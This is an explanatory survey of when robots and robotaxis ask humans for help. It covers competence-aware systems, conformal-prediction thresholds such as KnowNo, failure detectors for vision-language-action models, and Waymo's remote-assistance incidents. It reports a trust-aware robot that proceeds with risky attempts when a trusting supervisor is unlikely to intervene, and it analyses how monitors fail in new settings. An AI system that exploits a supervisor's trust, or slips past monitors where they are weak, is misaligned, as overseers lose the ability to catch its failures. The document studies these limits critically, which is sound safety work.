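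A CAS models a person as responding to the same situation in much the same way each time. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), the response depends on the robot's recent performance. People supervised a simulated robot as it picked objects off shelves, and they could interrupt it and take over with a joystick. The robot succeeded in 97 per cent of easy attempts and 75 per cent of hard ones, where an obstacle was in the way.

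The researchers used the behaviour of 33 people to estimate trust, a hidden variable that is either high or low. In hard trials, people let the robot carry on 94 per cent of the time when trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. The team earned 3 points for a success, 1 if the robot asked for help and none for an interruption, and lost 4 points for a failure.

The robot's best rule was never to ask in easy trials, and to ask in hard ones unless it estimated the probability of high trust at above about 0.73. A simple calculation gives nearly the same threshold. A hard attempt that nobody interrupts is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, while asking is worth 1. The attempt is therefore better only if the chance of no interruption exceeds 0.8, which corresponds to a trust probability of about 0.73 at the estimated response rates.

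In a test with 18 other people, the median score was 84 with this rule and 69 with a rule that left out trust. Under the second rule, the robot never asked for help, because the rule assigned 1.02 points to a hard attempt and 1 point to asking.

But the robot is equally likely to fail whether trust is high or low. It asks when trust is low because a distrustful person would probably interrupt anyway. With a trusting supervisor, who is least likely to step in, it proceeds and fails a quarter of the time. That may be acceptable when a failure means a dropped can. If the penalty for failure were 5 points instead of 4, an uninterrupted attempt would be worth 1 point, and asking would be the better choice in every hard trial, whatever the level of trust. For a robot that could hurt someone, the penalty assigned to failure matters much more than the estimate of trust.

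More recent work has come from other groups and does not build directly on the CAS model. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) question whether help is always useful. Their robot learns to predict how much progress it will make alone and how much a person's guidance would add, and it mostly asks for help when it expects to make little progress alone and to gain a lot from guidance.

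Twenty people, most of them novices, supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked its photographs of objects. They received an average of 17 alerts in ten minutes under a fixed rule, which raised an alert when the robot stalled or stopped covering new ground, and about 11 under the learned rule. The robot explored 678 square metres under the learned rule, compared with 596 under the fixed one, and people rated their workload lower. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the two rules.

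The rule carried over to a place quite unlike the simulated tunnels in which Jiang and colleagues had trained it. This is better evidence about new environments than any of the CAS experiments provide. But the rule measures success by area explored, so a robot that was exploring well would probably not ask for help even if it was heading towards a steep drop.

### Which assumptions fail somewhere new

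Basich and colleagues assume that the robot's own model is roughly correct wherever people let it act alone. This assumption is probably the first to fail in a new building. Suppose the push doors have stiffer springs, so the robot fails at 3 in 10. Acting alone now takes 90 seconds a door instead of 3, while having a person watch would take about 41 if the person overrides 35 per cent of attempts. But the robot still estimates 3 seconds for acting alone, because a CAS learns how people respond and does not relearn how doors behave.

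At level 3 there may also be nobody present to respond. In one of the 2020 experiments, a simulated car learned to pass a parked vehicle without human help, and after that the person gave it no more information. Unless someone checks the logs, a robot that has reached full autonomy could keep it long after conditions have changed.

The assumption that supervisors give consistent feedback is doubtful even in familiar places. In the 2022 simulations, a supervisor who gave the right response 80 per cent of the time had to respond about twice as often as one who was right 90 per cent of the time. The same paper reports data from two safety drivers in a real prototype car. The features in the car's model predicted their overrides poorly, and one feature that made a certain kind of override more likely with one driver made it less likely with the other. A remote centre where staff change every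 shift would need a feedback profile for each person, an extension the group suggests.

People also correct good and bad robots differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm placing coloured shapes in holes. The arm was set to get 75 per cent of placements right for half of the people and 25 per cent for the rest. People left 11 per cent of the poor robot's mistakes uncorrected, compared with 3 per cent of the good robot's. They made needless corrections in 2 per cent of the trials in which the poor robot would have succeeded, compared with 10 per cent for the good robot.

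The researchers had expected the reverse. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Basich and colleagues anticipate this kind of worry and argue that a person's responses will settle down as long as the robot's abilities stay fixed. But a new environment can change those abilities. If people treat a robot that has suddenly become worse as they treated the poor arm, they will miss more of its mistakes at a time when it is making more of them. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because each person saw a robot with only one level of ability.

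A CAS assumes that the supervisor knows what the robot cannot do, and this is the hardest assumption to keep. The system learns the robot's limits from a person, who may not know them in a new place either. If the supervisor wrongly approves of the robot opening heavy doors, the robot will learn to open them. Basich and colleagues propose training supervisors, giving them common criteria, and adding an "I don't know" signal that would make the robot gather more information before it acts.

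Another approach relies less on the supervisor. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024, revised April 2025) proposes that a machine calculate indicators of its self-confidence from its knowledge of the world, itself and its ability to carry out a task. Those indicators would still have to be accurate in places where that knowledge may be out of date.

A cautious operator could also withdraw the robot's permissions whenever it enters an unfamiliar building and let it earn them back. This fits the group's advice to start with tight limits where failure has serious consequences. But if the new building were as complicated as the simulated campus, earning them back could take another 275 to 375 responses, and the early trips would again need more supervision than the operator had become used to.

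## A robot that asks for help when it is unsure

A competence-aware system needs hundreds of human responses to learn when to ask for help. Another approach uses the robot's own confidence and sets in advance how unsure the robot may be before it has to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called KnowNo. The group, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, believed it was the first to use conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting how often predictions are wrong, with robots that plan in language. Researchers have since used similar thresholds to detect failures while a robot is moving.

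KnowNo is for robots whose planner is a large language model. The model receives a written description of the scene and an instruction, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The program then works in four steps:

1. The language model proposes four different next actions. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
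2. The program asks the model which option is correct, to be answered with a single letter. The probability the model gives each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The program discards every option whose confidence is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks from the remaining options or stops the robot.

The letters matter because a language model tends to give a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, regardless of what the sentences mean. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help in every trial of one set of tasks, compared with 79 per cent of trials when they used letters.

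### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

A language model can put 90 per cent of its confidence on a wrong answer, so the threshold has to come from cases where the right answer is known. These cases form the calibration set. For each one, a person labels the correct option and the program calculates

score = 1 − confidence in the correct option

A high score means that the model gave the right answer little confidence. The program sorts the *N* scores from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate ε, it takes the score in position

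*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

and calls it *q*. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 calibration cases and a permitted error rate of 15 per cent, *k* is 100 × 0.85, so *q* is the 85th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both options are above the threshold and the robot asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.85, no other option can reach 0.2, and the robot goes ahead.

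If the new case is like the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. In 85 of those places it is no larger than *q*, so the correct option stays on the list. Using the 85th score as *q* therefore gives at least an 85 per cent chance of keeping the correct option.

This argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A worse model produces higher scores, so *q* rises, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, in one set of tasks, the robot asked for help in 86 per cent of cases, up from 67 per cent, but the plans still met the target.

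The argument holds only if the 100 cases are exchangeable, which means they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Cases drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable.

The 85 per cent is an average over both new cases and the calibration sets that the researchers might have collected. With 99 cases in each set, about one set in a hundred would leave the true figure below 76 per cent. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold. By their formula, they had to calibrate for an error rate of about 11 per cent to be 99 per cent sure that the true rate would not exceed 15 per cent.

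An average error rate can also hide frequent failures on one kind of request. Suppose 90 per cent of requests are easy and 10 per cent are hard, and the correct option is missing from the robot's list for 10 per cent of the easy requests and 60 per cent of the hard ones. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 per cent, so the guarantee holds even though the robot fails on most of the hard ones.

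For a task with several steps, the program scores the whole sequence by the step where the model was least confident in the right action, so the guarantee covers the complete plan. It extends to the finished task only if the person always answers correctly, the written description includes everything relevant, and the robot can physically do what the plan requires.

### How often the robot asked

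In a simulation with a target success rate of 85 per cent, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table. It asked for help in 18 per cent of trials when the instruction used an unusual name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It asked in 69 per cent when the instruction was vague about position ("next to the green bowl") and in 79 per cent when it was vague about number ("a few blocks").

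Ren and colleagues also used real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed, with a target of 75 per cent. A mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them away or threw them out, with a target of 85 per cent. The main baseline, Simple Set, adds options from most to least confident until their combined confidence passes a chosen level. The researchers adjusted that level so that the robot would plan equally well with either method, then compared how often it asked for help with each.

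| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help made the robot much more likely to succeed. KnowNo's advantage over Simple Set was that it asked less often. In the kitchen, KnowNo's plans met the 85 per cent target, but the robot finished only 76 per cent of its tasks because it made mistakes in carrying out the plans, which the guarantee does not cover.

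The robot still asked for help often, partly because the researchers chose many ambiguous instructions. Without help, the kitchen robot's first choice was right 62 per cent of the time. If KnowNo asked in 67 per cent of similar trials, then in at least 29 per cent it asked although its first choice was right. Some of those first choices would have been lucky guesses between two drawers, so not all of these requests were needless. An operator can reduce requests by permitting more errors. In the simulations, lowering the permitted error rate led to more success and more requests.

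### Why an unfamiliar place breaks the guarantee

Suppose a company calibrates the robot in one office and then moves it to another building. The new cases don't come from the same source as the calibration cases, so a new score is no longer equally likely to fall in each of the 100 places. The robot can still apply the threshold of 0.2, but nobody knows what error rate it gives.

A different mix of requests is enough to cause this. If half the requests in the new building are the hard kind, the error rate in the earlier example rises from 15 to 35 per cent, even though the robot is no worse at either kind of request.

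A change in the right answer itself is more dangerous. Suppose the green bin was for compost in the old office but is for glass in the new one, and the description of the scene mentions only its colour. The language model gives the green bin a score of 0.9 for an apple core. Only that option passes the threshold, so the robot puts the apple core in with the glass without asking for help. A supervisor who judged the robot only by how often it asked would miss the mistake.

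A robot's average accuracy can mislead even if the robot never moves to a new setting. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot's inputs are related over time. For example, a car meets one kind of weather on a given trip, even if its developers trained it on many. They also consider every household a shift from the conditions in which developers train a robot arm. A robot could be right 85 per cent of the time across a thousand homes but only 50 per cent of the time in one family's home.

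Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect calibration cases in the home where it will work, with the person there supplying the right answers. In their experiments, labelling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. That may be reasonable for an office kitchen, but it is a lot to ask of every household, which would have to repeat the work when its habits changed.

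### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs could catch some of these changes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes one that compares a robot model's internal response to each input with its responses to the training data, accounting for how much those responses normally vary. A second check compares the robot's successive plans. The robot plans several movements ahead and replans before finishing them, so the plans overlap, and a sudden disagreement between them may signal trouble. Neither check needs recordings of failures.

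An input monitor can in principle raise an alarm before the robot moves, which gives the supervisor the most time to respond. But it can miss changes such as the green bin's new use or a resealed warehouse floor.

The whole-robot monitors that Sinha and colleagues want would have to separate serious errors from harmless ones. For a delivery drone, failing to detect an unfamiliar bird far away matters less than failing to detect a nearby tree. The monitor would also have to distinguish occasional errors from lasting ones, because one missed detection may be harmless while several in a row lead to a crash. Developers have to design the monitor together with the fallback, since an alarm is of little use if the drone responds by landing on a busy road. The proposal is a research agenda with no tested detector, so it includes no error rates.

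Hodge and colleagues add that developers should specify before deployment what immediate action to take after an alarm, how to assess its impact, and how to correct the cause. For a robot that depends on a supervisor, this would include who responds to the alarm and how soon.

### Thresholds for a robot in motion

KnowNo checks a plan before the robot acts. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the robot's movement. The paper's system, FAIL-Detect, comes mainly from the Toyota Research Institute and is for robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations.

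FAIL-Detect gives each moment of a task a score for how unusual it is. The best of its scoring methods uses a neural network trained only on successful demonstrations to turn the robot's observations into random noise with a known distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce values far from zero, so the score is the sum of the squared values.

The threshold changes during the task because scores may normally be higher when the gripper closes than when the arm moves through empty air. The researchers set the threshold at each moment by adding a margin to the average score of successful runs. They choose the margin so that at most 5 per cent of new successful runs should ever cross the threshold, again assuming that new runs are like the calibration runs. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet the 5 per cent limit.

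Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that the detector flags and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. The best-scoring method in each test averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

On average, the best methods raised alarms before a successful run would have finished. In the examples shown, though, the alarm comes as a part slips from the gripper or a fold fails, so a supervisor could prevent only what happens next. An older method checked the consistency of 256 predicted movements at each step, which took 1.45 seconds instead of about 0.04. In nearly all the simulated tests, its alarms came after the average successful run would have finished.

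### What recalibration costs

Xu and colleagues also tested whether thresholds set in familiar conditions still worked in new ones. In simulation, they raised a camera 10 centimetres partway through the task, and the thresholds still worked well. In one task on a real two-armed robot, they crumpled the towel it had to fold and put a spatula beside it. In another, they gave it a green towel to wipe up a spill, though it had trained only with white and grey ones. In these real-robot tests, most of the scoring methods did worse, and at times they flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones.

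The researchers note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. But a supervisor who gets an alarm on almost every run might as well watch the robot continuously.

Setting the threshold from successful runs in the new conditions improved accuracy, but someone has to obtain those runs first. The threshold for the crumpled towel came from 17 successes. The robot succeeded 58 per cent of the time, so 17 successes take about 29 attempts. A person has to watch all of them because the robot doesn't yet have a usable failure detector.

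The conformal formula needs at least 19 calibration cases to guarantee a 5 per cent error rate, because with fewer it requires a score beyond the end of the list of calibration scores. For the crumpled towel, the margin came from only 13 of the 17 successes (the other four set the average), so the 5 per cent limit was a target that the method could not guarantee. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the permitted error rate while the robot runs, but leave that to future work.

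### Vision-language-action models

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements directly. KnowNo's method cannot be used on them unchanged, because they have no list of options to show a person. According to *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector for these models, VLAs succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they were trained on and 30 to 60 per cent at new ones.

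The detector is a small neural network that takes the VLA's internal activity as input and produces a failure score at each step. The researchers trained it on recordings of successes and failures. They noticed that when one VLA failed in simulation, its internal activity looked similar across tasks, which suggested that a detector could work on tasks it was not trained on. They used successful runs to set a threshold that varies over time, as FAIL-Detect does.

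They tested it on a real arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and kept three out of training. Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. This was 87 per cent for familiar tasks and 64 per cent for the new ones. Random scores would give 50 per cent.

Two detectors based on unfamiliarity, including an adapted version of the best score from FAIL-Detect, got 52 and 46 per cent on the new tasks. They probably did so badly because a new task is unfamiliar whether or not the robot succeeds at it.

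False alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks when the researchers applied thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones. Warning times varied widely. In one simulated benchmark, the detector flagged 40 per cent of failures after the first step, long before a person watching the recording saw anything wrong. In the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or dropped something.

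Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, extend this work to current models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. They suspected that a detector trained on whole failed runs mostly learns to recognise the aftermath of a failure, so they trained theirs, VLA-TuG, only on the part before the failure. At the same rate of false alarms, it detected up to 30 per cent more failures early than the best previous learned detector. It also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp, so a supervisor would know what to look for.

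VLA-TuG's threshold has to meet two limits, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures flagged before they happen. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run where calibration certified a threshold, compared with 57 to 71 per cent of such runs for other detectors. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of certified runs, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for the others, so even in the best case VLA-TuG exceeded the limit in about one run in seven.

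*SAFECAST* (2026) notes that researchers generally calibrate such detectors in the original conditions, and tries adding deliberately altered examples to both training and calibration. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses the first camera image and the instruction to predict what kind of unfamiliar situation the robot is in, then uses that prediction to help predict whether the robot will fail. Both methods probably work best for the kinds of change that someone thought to include.

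### Missed failures against needless requests

Lowering the threshold on a failure score catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a group of robots does 1,000 tasks a day and fails at 5 per cent of them. A detector that catches 80 per cent of failures and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of successes produces 40 real alarms and 95 false ones, and misses 10 failures. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the false ones take more than three hours of a supervisor's day. A supervisor who finds that seven alarms in ten are false may start dismissing them.

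If the robots are moved somewhere they fail at 40 per cent of tasks, a detector that works exactly as well as before misses 80 failures instead of 10, even though its alarms become more trustworthy, with 320 out of 380 now real. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a bound on the probability that an alarm is real, which is useful to a supervisor but depends on how often the robot fails.

The right threshold depends on how much worse a failure is than a request for help. If clearing up after a failure takes 60 times as long as answering a request, and answering prevents the failure, the robot should ask whenever its chance of failing is above 1 in 60. The ratio may be close to one for a dropped sponge and in the thousands for a metal bowl in a microwave, so a single threshold for all tasks is a poor choice for a household robot. Companies whose robotaxis call for human help also have to weigh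 failures against requests.

### New tasks are not new places

These experiments provide little evidence about places absent from both training and calibration. Ren and colleagues drew their test cases from the same range of situations as their calibration cases. Xu and colleagues changed the towels and moved the camera, but the real robot stayed at the same workstation. In *SAFE*, "unseen" means a task kept out of the detector's training. The researchers used a published VLA without training it further, so the laboratory may well have been new to it, but they trained and calibrated the detector on runs recorded there. *FailureSpot* (2026) also calibrates on familiar tasks and tests on unfamiliar ones, and Podolinsky and colleagues likewise emphasise the shift to new tasks.

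A new task in a familiar room is probably an easier test than a new building, where the lighting, objects, layout and requests can all change together. If a detector's score falls from 87 to 64 per cent when only the task is new, an operator has no good reason to expect a higher score in a new building. Until someone has recorded enough runs there to measure the detector's errors, a lack of requests for help is weak evidence that the robot can work alone.

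## Robotaxis with on-call human helpers: Waymo in San Francisco and Austin

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, runs driverless taxis that contact a person when their software finds a situation ambiguous. KnowNo robots also request help when unsure, but Waymo's cars do so with passengers on board and traffic behind them. In February 2026 Waymo had more than 3,000 cars in six American cities and provided over 400,000 paid trips a week, according to its February 17 letter to US Senator Edward Markey. Two weeks earlier, Markey had asked seven companies how their vehicles used remote assistance.

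### How a car gets advice

The car's software starts the exchange by sending a request, such as a yes-or-no question about something in view or a request for a way around an obstacle. Waymo's system passes it to an available agent certified for that type of task. After answering, the agent returns to a general pool, and their next request may come from any other car.

The car does not have to follow the agent's answer. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before taking the suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

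No agent watches a car between requests. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time to send data in both directions. The car stays in control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone replies. It may also send a request when it could confidently continue without an answer, which Waymo describes as a useful redundancy.

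A more senior group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, towing and calls with the police. It also has the only tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, an agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

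### Why 43 cars per agent says little

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's public summary of its letter, reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet has since grown, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a recall in November 2026 covered 4,488 driverless cars.

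The ratio doesn't show how many cars one agent can handle (the fan-out), because that also depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. Suppose each answer takes 20 seconds. If each of the 43 cars requests help once an hour, the agent is busy for about 14 minutes of that hour. If each car requests help every ten minutes, the requests take 86 minutes of work per hour, more than one agent can do.

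As another rough check, Waymo's 400,000 trips a week come to about 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each agent on duty. If each trip led to one 20-second request, agents would spend about a fifth of their time handling requests.

Only the actual rate of help requests would settle the matter, and Waymo withheld it. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox also withheld theirs, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called the rate a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number is not material, because the cars resolve most requests themselves, and said that requests per mile had fallen over time. May Mobility replied that there is no standard way to count requests, so the companies' figures could mislead.

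Waymo has a point about the raw number of help requests, since a car that asks often out of caution may be safer than one that seldom asks. It would be more useful to know how often a car has to wait for an answer, how long the longest waits are, and how often the answer is wrong. Companies could agree on how to define these measures, which seems a better response to the lack of a standard than withholding the figures.

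Motional disclosed that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had fallen to about 6 per cent by 2026. Its cars have evidently become better at passing obstacles, but the drop in share doesn't show whether they request help less often overall.

### Advice, nudges and remote driving

The companies differ in what they let a remote person do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, lets a remote person give only advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says the trucks are designed so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them from a distance. Aurora also requires the truck to remain safe if no remote specialist responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.

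May Mobility's human agents can suggest or approve driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. This is closer to human approval before a risky action, though the vehicle still checks the choice and can reject it.

Tesla is the exception because its operators can drive the car remotely as a last resort. They can also give advice, change the car's path, or nudge it a short way forwards or backwards. According to Tesla's letter of March 26, an operator can take over only at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10. The system also limits acceleration, and checks the connection quality and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla says it has this option so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

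These limits amount to an operational design domain (ODD) for the remote driver. The speed limit matters most because it reduces how far the car travels during a delay. Markey's office cites 2019 research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 27 centimetres at 2 miles an hour, about 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour, and nearly 5 metres at 35 miles an hour.

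Crashes can still happen at low speeds. Tesla has reported at least one to federal regulators as a remote operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

Markey's office collected the following figures for one-way delay, also called latency. A dash means that its report has no figure.

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
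| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The omission matters more for Tesla, since its operators can drive the car.

When agents give advice, these delays are small compared with the seconds they need to look at the scene and answer. Markey's office objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines are two-thirds slower to reach than those in the United States, and that half a second may be too long in a dangerous situation. Whether the delay is dangerous depends largely on what the car does while it waits. The objection would be strong if cars needed the answer to avoid a crash, but the companies say they don't, because the car handles emergencies itself and pulls over if it loses the connection.

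### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights along major roads. Police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city advised people to stay at home.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo posted three days later, says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a human agent to confirm their choice. With so many lights out at once, these requests spiked and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

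The cars had a rule for this situation and mostly followed it. Each request for help was probably sensible for one car on an ordinary day, and Waymo says the practice had worked in smaller outages. The trouble came from many cars sending requests for the same reason at the same time, much as one gust of wind brought down several drones at Fort Campbell. Waymo plans its staffing from the trips and mileage it expects and from records of requests by city and time of day, which include few days like this one.

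Waymo's account does not include how many cars stopped or how long they waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith describes cars that appeared to have stopped in junctions and moving lanes, with some robotaxis blocking others.

Smith considers this a classification problem as well as a traffic problem. On SAE's scale of automation, a level 4 vehicle needs no human to take over, because it can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs at level 3. Smith has pressed SAE for four years to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

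Before Waymo published its account, Smith offered three explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The power cut might have disabled wireless communications. The agents might have been giving advice that the cars kept rejecting. Or the companies might be bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays far longer than a shortage of agents alone would. Waymo's mention of a backlog fits the third explanation best but does not rule out the second.

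### A queue with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows how quickly a pool of agents can become overwhelmed. All its figures are assumptions except the 70 agents and 3,000 cars.

If each answer takes 20 seconds, an agent can answer three requests a minute, and 70 agents can answer 210. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars sends one request every 30 minutes on a normal day. That makes 100 requests a minute, so the agents are busy just under half the time.

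Suppose a power outage in one city causes 800 of the cars to request help every 2 minutes. Those cars send 400 requests a minute, and the other 2,200 send about 73. The total of about 473 is more than twice what the agents can answer, so the backlog grows by about 263 requests a minute.

The queue would eventually stop growing, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send another question. If every car waits for its answer, the queue levels off when each response takes about three and a half minutes. At that point, roughly 510 of the 800 cars in the blackout are stopped. About 230 cars in areas where the lights still work are also stopped, because they share the same pool of agents.

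Even if agents took 10 seconds per request instead of 20, they could handle only 420 requests a minute, which is still below 473. At the original speed, the company would need about 158 agents within minutes, 88 more than it had on duty. The original 70 agents could just keep up if each of the 800 cars sent a request less often, about once every six minutes.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some checks that might catch a mistake at junctions where a police officer may be directing traffic. Rivers reports that one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. That fault may be unrelated to the change, but a confirmation request could catch this kind of mistake.

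Another remedy is to put fewer cars on the road. In its letter to Markey, Zoox says it tracks how busy its agents are and will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more agents or move work to another centre when necessary. Withdrawing cars works best before they get stuck, because a car waiting in a junction can't easily leave the service.

Smith also suggests that an operator may have to free blocked cars in a particular order. A system that treats each request separately might respond first to the request from the car at the back of a jam, even though that car cannot move until the one in front does.

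### School buses: a fault in the software

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar earlier incidents were likely, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

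Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. Its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains the fault. The cars had a feature to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on.

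Waymo finished installing a correction on November 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. The fault was in the car's software, which did not flag the situation as uncertain and so did not call an agent. The cars had been driving among school buses for years, but an update to one part of the software changed how they behaved around the buses.

### A wrong answer from a person

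On January 12, 2026, shortly before 8 a.m. and in clear weather, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus's lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

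The car stopped, identified the right question and sent it to a human helper, as designers of on-call help intend. The helper answered incorrectly, and the NTSB has not explained why.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the cause, because the usual delay to Waymo's American centres is 150 milliseconds and the car had already been standing in front of an active bus while four other vehicles went by. It seems at least as plausible that the agent saw an unclear image, looked too quickly or misunderstood the question. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage them to rush, though the NTSB's account contains no evidence that this happened here.

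### What the power to reject advice was worth

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. The Austin car did follow such advice, and Markey's office says this casts doubt on the companies' assurance.

The reason is probably that a car can check some kinds of help but not others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car's sensors can detect the conflict. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the car could not determine with confidence itself, so the car could not detect that the answer was wrong. The road ahead was presumably clear, so driving on did not conflict with anything the sensors could measure.

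The car's ability to reject a helper's advice therefore protects mainly against collisions. It still has some value at a school bus, since the car might have braked for a child who ran out. But the law requires drivers to stay stopped so that a child's safety does not depend on somebody braking in time.

Waymo could make better use of the car's uncertainty estimates. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the car estimates a 60 per cent chance that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99 per cent of the time. After an agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to about 1.5 per cent. If passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when that chance is below about 0.1 per cent, so one "No" is not enough.

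A second agent who also answered "No" would bring the chance down to about 0.015 per cent. This assumes the two agents make mistakes independently, which they might not if both saw the same poor image. A second opinion would also add to the agents' workload, but a company could reserve it for questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

A car with more power to reject human advice may stay stuck, because the problem that made it request help may also make it reject the answer. One of Smith's explanations for the San Francisco jams was that the cars may have found none of the agents' suggestions acceptable.

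### What regulators did next

The January incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished correcting its software. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the violations the agency had identified took place after the correction, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

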